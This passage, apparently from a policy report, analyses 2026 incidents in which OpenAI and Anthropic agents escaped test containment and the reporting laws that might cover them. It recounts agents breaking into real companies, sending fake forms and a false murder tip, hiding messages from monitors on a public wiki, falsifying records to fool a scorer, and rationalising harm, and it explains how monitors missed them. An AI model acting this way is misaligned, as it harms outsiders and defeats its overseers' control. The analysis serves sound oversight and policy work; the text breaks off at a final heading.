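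The term also makes OpenAI look a little better than it should. The attack was a warning to other companies, which knew nothing about the message boards in May, but OpenAI had already had warnings that could have prevented the harm to Hugging Face. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reported that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing resources to build cyber defences, and for details of the hack that the rest of the industry could study.

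OpenAI's next failure came on September 20, two months after it had identified its agents as the attackers. An agent in a training run got past the company's restrictions and reached a public chatbot on the internet. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI admitting that its safety case, the written argument that the run was safe, had assumed the model could not reach the live internet. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that a kill switch also failed.

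The new precautions had not prevented a second escape, even after weeks of work on isolating the models, but OpenAI reacted very differently than it had in June. It stopped the affected run, although nobody had reported an attack on another company. It then paused all training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed the repair and tried to break through the restrictions itself. Campbell (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* that the company went further in October and ended internet access during the training of its frontier models. Cutting off access removes a route the agents had repeatedly exploited, whereas the July repair had closed only the particular flaw they had used.

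## Incidents found late or by outsiders

After OpenAI announced on July 21 that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic searched the records of its own tests for similar incidents, and a few independent researchers searched the public internet. Both found incidents that had begun months earlier.

| Event | Began | Who found it, and when | Time before discovery | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
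| OpenAI agents on a German wiki | May 24 | Outside researchers, late August | About 3 months | September 4 |
| Three break-ins during Anthropic's security tests | April at the earliest | Anthropic, July 24 | About 3 months for the earliest | July 30 |
| A fourth break-in | January | Anthropic, August | About 7 months | September 9 |
| 20 visa applications sent by Claude | One in May, 19 in August | Anthropic, late September | Over 4 months for the first | October 9 |
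| False murder tip sent by Claude | July 18 | Anthropic, September 28 | 72 days | October 9 |

The wiki's dates are when the first edit succeeded and when outsiders discovered it, because OpenAI has not said when its own staff found out.

### The German wiki

DseWiki was a German programming wiki that anyone could edit, though hardly anyone still did. OpenAI's agents, which were working on timed web research tasks, used it to leave one another answers and tips for cheating and hiding from human monitors. OpenAI hadn't meant them to write anything on the public internet.

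The programmer Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, dates the first test edits to May 11. Agents started leaving messages on OpenAI's internal service within days of that date. They began posting on DseWiki on May 24, and a moderator noticed and started cleaning up on June 2. From June 16 the agents made about 13,000 edits in a week. When they saw that pages were disappearing, they made backup copies. The edits stopped on June 22, apart from a final burst on July 1 and 2. The researchers put the total at about 18,000 posts, according to tbreak, though Reuters reported over 15,000 edits.

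The wiki's moderator noticed the posts within nine days but treated them as spam, although TNW's *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* states that nobody noticed until late August. Large numbers of links on a neglected website are usually spam. About half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, but anybody can choose such a name. A volunteer who suspected an escaped AI agent would also have had no obvious place to report it.

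OpenAI's staff may have known in June as well. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that the activity stopped abruptly after visits from web addresses linked to OpenAI. The researchers took this as a sign that employees had found the agents and shut them down. If they are right, somebody at OpenAI had seen agents using a public website as a message board nearly three weeks before the Hugging Face breach. Reuters' anonymous sources said only that OpenAI officials had learned of the incident some weeks before September, and that people inside the company, including legal advisers, had resisted efforts to investigate more widely. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged an investigation.

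OpenAI's monitoring may have caught the agents without the public hearing about it, so this evidence doesn't establish the claim in TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* that none of the monitoring in place caught them. After the Hugging Face attack, two members of Congress had asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases, and one of them said it had refused to answer. OpenAI confirmed the wiki incident on September 5, the day after the researchers and Reuters published. It called the incident a case of misalignment and promised a framework for disclosing such events.

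The researchers had no access to OpenAI's records. To look for traces of other agents on the internet, they used a Chinese AI model to suggest kinds of websites, then checked them. Others soon joined in, and by September 10 volunteers had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 sites, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that one was a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher, where agents had made nearly 30 edits between May and July.

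Most of the incidents the volunteers found were small, and many were not independently confirmed. Outsiders can read what an agent posted but often can't tell who was running it. They also can't see messages on a company's internal systems, such as the message boards that preceded the Hugging Face attack. They can show that a company has missed or withheld something, but not how much.

The public databases recorded the incident even later. The OECD monitor's entry, *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026), carries the date of the first press reports, and its machine-written summary gives May 2023 as the start of the incident, which is three years too early. Using that entry to measure how long such incidents go unnoticed would give a badly wrong answer.

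### Four break-ins during security tests

Anthropic began its review on July 23, two days after OpenAI's announcement. It stopped all its hacking tests that day and had identified three cases by the next day. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude broke into a real organisation's systems.

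Like OpenAI's agents, the models had to retrieve a flag, in this case from a fictional target. Irregular, an outside company, had built the tests. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. The models also ran without the filters that customers' models have.

In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target and got into a database containing several hundred rows of the company's data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems within about an hour. It then used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

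The fourth case was the oldest. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that in January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its exercise impossible and tried to stop, but a flaw in the test prevented it. The model then broke into a third party's system, gained administrator-level access and read one person's private information. The run ended only when the model used up its computing budget.

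This incident was a precursor of the other three in the strict sense, because the same partner had built the test and the model reached the internet by a route that a later model also used. If someone had noticed it in January, Anthropic would have had about three months to close the connection before the next known break-in. Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the tests had been properly isolated.

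There was also time to intervene during the incidents, since each run involved 10 to 34 hours of active work. But Anthropic had concentrated on monitoring its internal coding agents. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) concedes that this work had overlooked evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". The company monitored some high-risk tests live, but for most it reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

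Sampling is a poor way to find something this rare. The four incidents involved seven runs. If a company reads a random 1% of its transcripts, the chance that the sample includes at least one of the seven is 1 − 0.99<sup>7</sup>, or about 7%. Even with a 10% sample, the chance is only 52%, and the reviewer would still have to recognise the incident.

### Searching old records

Anthropic's first internal review missed the January case because it relied on an AI agent to find the tests with internet access, and the agent overlooked a batch. Staff found that batch in August while collecting transcripts for an outside investigation by METR.

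Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to hacking. It first filtered them for simple signs of internet access, such as web addresses. This left 9.2 million transcripts, about 2%, which Claude then read for signs of harmful behaviour. At one transcript a minute, a person would need nearly 80 working years to read those 9.2 million, and about 4,000 to read the full set.

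This search found the four known cases again and no others as severe. Finding known cases is a useful check, much like planting misbehaviour to see whether a monitor catches it. But all four involved a model breaking into outside systems over the internet, which is what Anthropic had designed the search to find. The first stage discarded any transcript that showed no sign of internet access, so the second stage could not recover any that were wrongly discarded.

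Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is about one in 120 million, but this figure doesn't measure how dangerous the models are in ordinary use. Most of the transcripts showed no sign of internet access, and many came from work in which nobody had asked the model to attack anything. Adding more transcripts like these would lower the rate without making any model safer.

The same model can look almost perfectly safe or dangerous by default, depending on which situations are counted. Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of UK AISI's 43 test runs, or about one in five. UK AISI had deliberately given the model internet access. When Anthropic recreated a misconfigured test that could not be solved within its limits, Mythos 5 was willing to take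 a severely harmful action about 80% of the time.

The models customers use have filters that these tests lacked, and customers rarely ask a model to break into a system. But customers use the models far more, often with internet access they granted on purpose. To estimate the danger to customers, Anthropic would need to know how often ordinary tasks put a model in a situation like these, and how the model then behaves. The runs also weren't independent, because all four incidents stemmed from one fault in the setup.

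Unlike live monitoring, searching old records lets investigators ask questions nobody had thought of when the events happened. Before July, Anthropic didn't know that some tests it thought were sealed were open to the internet. Once OpenAI's announcement suggested what to look for, Anthropic took only a day to find three cases that had gone unnoticed for up to about three months. But the search came too late to stop any of them. Such a search can warn only of future incidents, and only if the company has kept complete records.

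### A corrected diagnosis

Anthropic's first report, on July 30, described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a model failure. Claude had written in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, and Anthropic largely accepted that it believed this. In September, Anthropic withdrew that conclusion and wrote that it shouldn't have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said.

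Its researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from various points in the incident, with clearer evidence that the internet was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also showed separate copies of the model individual outputs from the systems it had reached, without the rest of the run. These copies were much more likely to recognise that a system was real. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way allowed it to continue, and that it was reckless about the harm.

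The reruns also undermined the most hopeful part of the first report, where Anthropic took some comfort that its newest model, the internal one, had stopped by itself. When the researchers reran that model, it continued the attack most of the time, so it may have stopped the first time by luck.

The right response depends on which explanation is correct. If the cause was a misconfigured test, closing the connection solves the problem. If the model tends to explain away signs that it is doing harm, the same thing could happen wherever the signs are ambiguous. Anthropic published its first diagnosis six days after finding the cases, and OpenAI's first account of the Hugging Face attack also got the motive partly wrong. A quick report usefully alerts others to an incident, but they should treat its explanation as provisional.

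Anthropic had seen milder versions of both faults. In a business simulation, for example, Claude Fable 5 found reasons to join in price-fixing after calling it unethical. The company had published such findings in its models' safety documents, but its checks before release hadn't shown that the faults could be this serious. Smaller failures came first, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, but they didn't show how serious the later ones would be.

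In the recreated test, the newer models Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with 80% for Mythos 5. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so it is hard to know how they would behave in a real one.

### Visa forms and a murder tip

On October 9 Anthropic disclosed another group of incidents, which its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts into four kinds. Claude had run commands on a server by exploiting a basic flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, obtained data that was supposed to require a fee or an access code, and got around limits on a tool for reading web pages. The report doesn't name the organisations involved, but two of them spoke publicly.

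*Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that a model sent the State Department a non-immigrant visa application in May and 19 more in August through the public form on its website. The department processed none of them and said that nobody had hacked its systems. The May application was a clear warning about three months before the other 19, but Anthropic didn't find any of the applications until late September.

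The other was the Philadelphia police. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that during a test involving randomly selected websites, Claude came to one that collects information about unsolved murders. It submitted an invented tip, posing as someone who might know about the case.

Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28, 72 days after it was made, and told the police on October 7. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable. Reporting the tip immediately after discovery would have cut the 81-day delay by nine days at most.

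Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than the break-ins, and they did little direct harm. But they raise doubts about one of its earlier reassurances. In September the company had written that the behaviour in the break-ins was unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to carry out a cyberattack. The police tip came from a test that involved only visiting websites. Its cause may be different, but it shows that a model can do something harmful to outsiders without being told to attack.

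The tip had been in Anthropic's records since July, but the company didn't find it until 19 days after publishing the results of its search of 481 million transcripts. The search may not have covered that test, or it may have ranked a false form well below a break-in. A search for the most severe cases can easily miss smaller ones, which may be more useful as precursors.

### Why the people affected noticed so little

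By July 30 Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations covered in its first report, and neither had detected the break-in. The models had used simple, well-known methods, and an organisation vulnerable to those probably doesn't watch its systems closely either. An intruder with a working password can also look much like an employee logging in. In the Mythos 5 case, the security company's scanner existed to install and examine unfamiliar software, so a strange package was not unusual.

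Other defences worked, but nobody learned that an AI model was responsible. The public software library automatically removed the malicious package, and the police website's filter marked the false tip as spam. The wiki moderator's deletions had much the same effect. Organisations deal with too much spam and malicious software for it to make sense to investigate every piece, so reports from victims are likely to miss the events that ordinary defences stop.

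Hugging Face did notice its intruders, but they had spent days on its servers and left thousands of recorded events. A single form or login leaves far less to find. For incidents that small, the company running the model usually has the best evidence, and often the only record that identifies the model.

### What Anthropic changed

After the July discoveries, Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models and briefly paused internal ones. It also suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks, and some were still waiting for a manual review at the end of August. By then it had resumed both kinds of hacking tests and added a live monitor to the internal ones. If a model tries to escape a test or unexpectedly gets internet access, the monitor blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

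Before each evaluation, outside testers must now confirm that the environment is sealed and that the exercise has a solution, because agents given an impossible task tend to look for workarounds. Anthropic also wants limits written as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet," which still apply if someone misconfigures the test. A statement like "You do not have internet access" would then be false, and may lead the model to doubt that what it sees is real.

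The company tested several monitors on the first three incidents. Its new live monitors caught the behaviour reliably, though the company had built them after learning about the incidents. Monitors that read the models' reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the monitor also accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated. Checking the model's actions against independent evidence, such as network records, would avoid relying on that argument.

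These measures focused on hacking tests and high-risk training. Claude sent 19 of the 20 visa applications in August, the month Anthropic was putting the measures in place. In October the company switched off Claude's internet access in all internal testing until it could confirm that its security and monitoring reliably catch such behaviour.

METR is investigating all four break-ins, with much better access than it had at OpenAI. Its agreement with Anthropic runs for eight weeks and can be extended, whereas it had six days on OpenAI's premises. The agreement covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with the investigators.

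## Reporting laws tested against the incidents of 2026

Outsiders learned of the 2026 incidents mainly because a company chose to disclose them, or because a victim or a volunteer noticed something odd. Laws requiring companies to report incidents are recent. In July 2025, Wei and Heim found such requirements for general-purpose AI only in China and the European Union. California's law took effect in January 2026, and those in New York and Illinois take effect in January 2027.

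| Law | Who must report | To whom | Deadline | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developers | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Frontier developers | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | 72 hours | January 2027 |
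| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | EU AI Office | "Without undue delay" | August 2025, with fines since August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring | National authorities | 2 to 15 days | December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system |

### One definition in three states

The three states define a "critical safety incident" in the same words. According to AGORA's copy of the California law, a developer must report:

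- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, including theft or tampering, if it results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a frontier model, if it causes death or bodily injury
- a frontier model's use of deception against its developer to undermine the developer's controls or monitoring, if this happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour and demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk"

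Only the deception category can cover an event that has hurt nobody. If thieves copied the weights of a model that could help an amateur build a weapon, the developer would not have to report the theft as a critical safety incident until somebody was injured.

The deadlines differ in both length and starting point. California's 15 days run from the day the developer discovers the incident. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the 72 hours begin when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or earlier if it knows enough for a "reasonable belief" that one has. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a similar rule in Illinois. Such rules make it harder for a company to delay reporting by prolonging its investigation.

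The required report gives the date, the reasons the event qualifies and a "short and plain statement" of what happened. The states' reporting forms also include a question about whether the incident involved internal use. New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million from a large developer (one with annual revenue above $500 million) for a first failure to report and up to $3 million for each later one.

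*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that New York's governor signed the final version on March 27, 2026, so the law had been enacted but was not yet in force during the summer's incidents. In Illinois, the duty to publish a safety framework begins in January 2028, a year after the law itself takes effect, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

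New York and Illinois, like California, require large developers to summarise any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. This duty seems relevant to the Hugging Face attack, which began in an internal test, but it only requires developers to summarise their assessments, not to report events. The OpenAI leaders who handled the July outage didn't know about the message boards, so a summary written in June would probably not have mentioned the boards.

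A company can also make its summaries less informative by doing fewer or less rigorous risk assessments. Arnold and Llerena (2026) warn in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that tying a reporting duty to these assessments encourages companies to skip or weaken them, unless the law sets a minimum standard for the assessments.

The internal-use summaries may also not reach the federal government. California's law lets officials forward reports of critical safety incidents to it, but that permission doesn't cover the summaries. New York's law lets officials forward both. Arnold and Llerena find the restriction in some states confusing, because the summaries are among the most likely sources of information relevant to national security, and states are poorly equipped to handle national security matters alone.

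### The Hugging Face attack under state law

The attack injured nobody and caused limited financial harm, so only the deception category could apply. Arnold and Llerena, writing for the Institute for Law & AI in July, examined each of that category's conditions.

They thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI by getting round its restrictions and trying to pass its test with stolen information. But the agents might just have used every available means of solving the task, and nobody outside OpenAI knew yet whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. METR's discovery of falsified records in August made the case for deception much stronger. It didn't settle the question, because the agents were mostly trying to fool an automated scorer, and OpenAI could argue that a scorer is not part of its "controls or monitoring".

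The attack happened during an evaluation, so KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* concludes that the law expressly excludes it. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, and the law's wording supports them. The exclusion covers only an evaluation designed to elicit "this behavior", meaning the deception. OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking inside a sealed environment, not deception or an attack on a real company.

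The hardest condition to meet is that the event demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena doubt that an attack with so little damage is close enough to mass injury or a billion-dollar loss to meet this condition. The law also sets no baseline for measuring an increase. OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot", which supports the case for reporting, but a warning about what later models might do doesn't demonstrate a risk from the models involved.

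They conclude that the law arguably did not require a report. They also object to the test, because it requires a developer to know whether an event involved deception or increased risk before it has to report. Developers often can't tell until somebody has investigated the event, and a reporting law should produce that information.

California's officials were more definite. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. He spoke 16 days before OpenAI and METR published most of the evidence about falsified records. A spokesperson later said that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

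Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with the law. The lack of critical safety incident reports doesn't settle the question, because it could mean that nothing serious has happened, that serious events fell outside the law's definition, or that a company broke the law by not reporting.

Even a clear duty to report would have added little in July. OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on July 20 and told the public on July 21. A 72-hour deadline would not have expired until July 23, and California's not until August 4. The short report that the law requires would also have left out most of what investigators needed. Arnold and Llerena asked about the strength of the test environment, the agents' instructions, how long OpenAI took to detect the breach, its plans for restarting the tests, and whether it had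 seen similar incidents before. OpenAI had seen such incidents since May, but the public learned this only in late August.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told KQED in July that he still considered it a strong law. He later told Mission Local that SB 1047, his earlier bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered the attack. That bill would have required annual outside audits and a way to shut models down. According to Mission Local, OpenAI's leaders opposed SB 1047 but have since called for strengthening SB 53.

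SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates each year, starting in January 2027, to the definitions of a frontier model and of the developers the law covers. It does not require this for the definition of a critical safety incident, which matters most for incident reporting. Arnold and Llerena would let an agency refine the reporting rules as people learn which events are informative. New York's new office can make rules, and its annual reports must recommend any changes the law needs.

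### The EU's duties

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to "keep track of, document and report" relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures, as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Reports are due "without undue delay", and the EU's code of practice, which companies can sign to show how they will comply, sets fixed deadlines. According to TNW, these are five days for cybersecurity breaches and fifteen for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. OpenAI has signed the whole code. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

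The Act's definition of a serious incident is broader than the American states' but still requires harm. As quoted by DLA Piper (2025), it covers an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly" leads to one of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
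- serious harm to property or the environment

Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems to plan how they will collect and analyse evidence about a system's performance throughout its life, which is post-market monitoring in the strict sense. Article 73 requires them to report serious incidents to the authority in the country where the incident happened. *EU AI Act Serious Incident Reporting*, a practical guide for companies, lists a general deadline of 15 days after the provider becomes aware of the incident, with 10 days for a death and 2 days for the most severe or widespread cases.

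The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the first aim of this reporting as "an early warning system" that lets authorities spot harmful patterns. That could work for adoption-scaled risks. If a hiring system wrongly rejects disabled applicants in several countries, the reports may reveal the fault while most employers are still deciding whether to buy the system. But reports that companies file only after serious harm are of little use against threshold-triggered risks.

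Companies don't have to file these reports yet. The rules were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment in force since July postponed the duties to December 2, 2027 for some high-risk systems and August 2, 2028 for others, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The postponement did not affect the Hugging Face case, which involved a research test and not a high-risk product.

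### Whether Article 55 reached an unreleased model

The AI Act doesn't apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service. MLex (2026) notes that this exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but nobody knows how it applies when a model escapes from a test that was supposed to be sealed. OpenAI's agents carried out a real attack during part of what the company had planned as a laboratory test.

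The Commission told MLex that internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market, and that it would judge each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this "is not enough for legal certainty". He said the Act would need updating if the exemption covered such escapes. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, argued that the existing law can't be read as creating a "regulatory black hole" once an experimental agent starts operating in the real world.

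Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that OpenAI did have to report the Hugging Face attack but that companies may not have to report future incidents. OpenAI informed the AI Office, so European officials learned of the attack despite the dispute over whether the law required a report, but they might not learn of the next one. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model already on sale, which makes it easier to argue that Article 55 applied. If every agent had run on the unreleased research model, a company that preferred to stay silent would have had a much stronger legal argument for doing so.

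A duty that depends on a model's release also gives companies the weakest obligations when their models have the fewest safeguards. OpenAI's hacking test, for example, ran without several of the protections that its customers' agents have. The American state laws are better in this respect because they apply to internal use, but their definition of an incident is too narrow to cover most of what happens there.

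The Commission can also learn about models by requesting information from companies. By early September it had sent requests to more than 30 AI companies, its first regulatory step under the Act. But the EU's rules don't require independent investigations of incidents, or require companies to share the lessons with the rest of the industry, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 GovAI policy brief by Zaheed Kara.

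### OpenAI's report on the German wiki

OpenAI also filed a report with the Commission about its agents' use of the German wiki. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, confirmed this but wouldn't say when the report arrived, according to TNW. Without that date, outsiders can't judge whether OpenAI met the requirement to report without undue delay. The agents had been on the wiki since May, and OpenAI officials reportedly knew some weeks before September.

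It is also unclear which obligation the report was meant to satisfy. The agents stole nothing, and nobody has shown measurable harm, so neither the five-day nor the fifteen-day deadline clearly applied. TNW points out that a model behaving in ways nobody intended, with no concrete damage, "has no obvious reporting clock". OpenAI may have reported voluntarily, which is encouraging but isn't evidence that the law would require a less cooperative company to report.

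In some ways the wiki fits California's deception category better than the attack on Hugging Face does. The agents advised one another on hiding from human monitors, not just from a scorer, and their web research tasks were not designed to elicit deception. But the wiki less clearly demonstrated a catastrophic risk, because the agents posted on a neglected website rather than breaking into a company. Mission Local reports that SB 53 did not cover the wiki incident or the break-ins at Anthropic.

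California has a form for the public to report critical safety incidents. The wiki's moderator could have used it in June, but would have had to explain why a flood of strange posts met a definition involving deception and catastrophic risk. Officials must review developers' reports but only "may" review those from the public.

### Federal guidance and the White House's demand

The United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI. Two days after OpenAI's announcement in July, members of Congress from both parties introduced the FRONTIER Act, a frontier AI oversight bill whose full title mentions reporting, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. In October, federal agencies and the White House acted without waiting for Congress.

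*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), by the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, contains the definitions best suited to early warning. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI. The document defines a control incident as one in which AI agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits or oversight their operator has imposed, even if nobody outside the company is affected. A control near miss is an event that didn't become a control incident but created a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of one.

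These terms would have covered the summer's events from the beginning. It was a control incident when OpenAI's agents took administrator control of a shared service in June, although no outsider was harmed. The posts on the German wiki also qualify. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) points out that the visa applications Claude sent to the State Department probably do too. A developer using these definitions wouldn't have to decide whether an agent had intended to deceive anyone or whether the event foreshadowed a catastrophe.

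The definitions leave out misuse. An agent's actions are not "uninstructed" if a person directs it to do harm or an attacker takes control of it with hidden commands. The espionage campaign that Anthropic caught in 2025 and the use of Claude to plan bird flu experiments would therefore not have counted as control incidents. The guidance helps with warnings about loss of control but not about weapons.

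Several of the ten recommended practices address failures from the summer. The agencies say companies should give outsiders a way to report suspicious agents, which the wiki's moderator lacked. Companies should also keep evidence, notify the government and the people affected, and verify that their containment works before restarting an agent. OpenAI's restart in July showed the need for that last step. The agencies leave some work for later, including a way to score an incident's severity.

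In *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, Johnson (2026) calls this advice the federal government's most detailed cybersecurity guidance for test environments but stresses that it is voluntary.

A week earlier, after Anthropic disclosed the visa applications, the White House's Super Intelligence Force had told AI companies to disclose incidents immediately and remedy any harm. The task force called this a national security obligation, not a voluntary step, but its statement specified no penalty or means of enforcement (Aydogan, 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*). It then asked Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, to design a reporting process. Companies have political reasons to comply, since the government is a large customer and can make business harder for them in other ways, but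 it isn't clear what would happen to one that refused.

State law could make federal standards binding for some companies. California's Office of Emergency Services may approve a federal law or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to the state's own. A developer can then choose to follow that document instead, but breaks state law if it does not comply with it. California could therefore approve a federal standard that defines incidents more broadly, provided it was also equivalent in other respects, such as deadlines. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version before it was signed, adds the condition that the federal document require independent audits.

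### Should companies have to report near misses?

GovAI wants mandatory reporting to cover near misses, as well as incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. The Frontier Model Forum worries about overload and candour, and prefers companies to share precursors voluntarily.

The Hugging Face case offers a rough test of what a reporting duty could have achieved. The table shows when OpenAI would have reported each of its early signals if a law had covered them and the company had waited until each deadline. It compares those dates with July 11, when the agents first obtained confidential data from Hugging Face's production servers.

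| What staff noticed | Report due within 72 hours | Report due within 15 days |
|---|---|---|
| An agent using a message board, around May 26 | About 43 days before the breach | About 31 days before |
| Suspicious network activity, June 27 | 11 days before | 1 day after |
| Agents' control of a shared service, July 5 | 3 days before | 9 days after |

California's 15-day deadline would have been fast enough for the observation in May but too slow for the others. Even a timely report wouldn't have stopped the attack by itself. An official would have had to see what the report implied, which OpenAI's own staff had failed to do with more information, and then persuade or order the company to stop its tests. None of the three state laws explicitly lets the agency that receives a report halt a test in response.

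The duty might have helped more inside OpenAI. To decide whether the May observation was reportable, the team that made it would have had to tell the company's lawyers and probably its senior managers. The leaders who restarted the tests on July 7 might then have known about the message boards. But the team would first have had to recognise that the event might be reportable, which is much easier under a definition based on what an agent did than under one based on catastrophic risk.

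The Forum's worry about volume is reasonable. Suppose a company's agents perform 100 million tasks a year and try to get round a restriction in one task out of 100,000. That would be 1,000 reports a year, or about 20 a week. With ten such companies, officials would receive about 200 reports a week, but five analysts who each needed a day per report could read only 25.

But officials don't need a separate report on every event. Arnold and Llerena suggest periodic reports for most events and an urgent response for a small number of severe cases. Companies could combine similar events into totals. The law could require only a brief notice at first if a full report would distract staff from stopping an incident. For example, a company might immediately report that agents had reached the internet from a sealed test, and include failed attempts in a quarterly table. The table should also give the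 number of tasks attempted, so officials can allow for growth in use.

The Forum's voluntary information-sharing agreement didn't give Anthropic the warning it needed to find its own break-ins earlier. The agreement covers exploitable flaws, threats involving unauthorised access to models or manipulation of them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, according to Future of Life Institute. OpenAI and Anthropic both take part. Staff at OpenAI saw one of its agents using a message board in May, but Anthropic began searching its records for escaped agents only after OpenAI's public announcement on July 21. OpenAI may not have considered the May sighting worth sharing, or may have shared something that prompted no search.

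This evidence better supports a legal duty to report escapes from containment than a duty to report every near miss. An escape is a fairly clear event that leaves records, and one company's report can help others find their own escapes. Voluntary sharing still makes sense for ambiguous signs, such as a model becoming slightly better at hiding its reasoning, because a legal definition would either miss most cases or include far too many.

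### Independent investigation

GovAI would also require an independent investigation of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack had agreed not to examine OpenAI's safeguards, so they couldn't determine why staff hadn't acted on the earlier signals. Other companies have the most to learn from those decisions. An investigator with legal powers would not have to accept such limits to gain access. Arnold and Llerena similarly want agencies to be able to demand more information after a serious event, since no standard form can cover every question.

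Investigators also need records. OpenAI's repair on July 5 wiped the agents' message board, and Hugging Face couldn't tell whose agents had attacked it. GovAI therefore recommends that the law specify what data developers must keep and require more reliable ways of tracing an agent to the company that runs it. Tracing would also help the public, since a website owner could contact an agent's operator instead of deleting its posts as spam.

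GovAI also proposes that, after an investigation, developers be required to plan how to fix the failure and that someone check that they have done so. Under the existing state laws, a company can file its short statement on time and change nothing, unless its published safety framework commits it to do more. All three laws require large developers to follow their own frameworks, and from 2028 independent auditors in Illinois will check whether they have.

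### Legal exposure and candour

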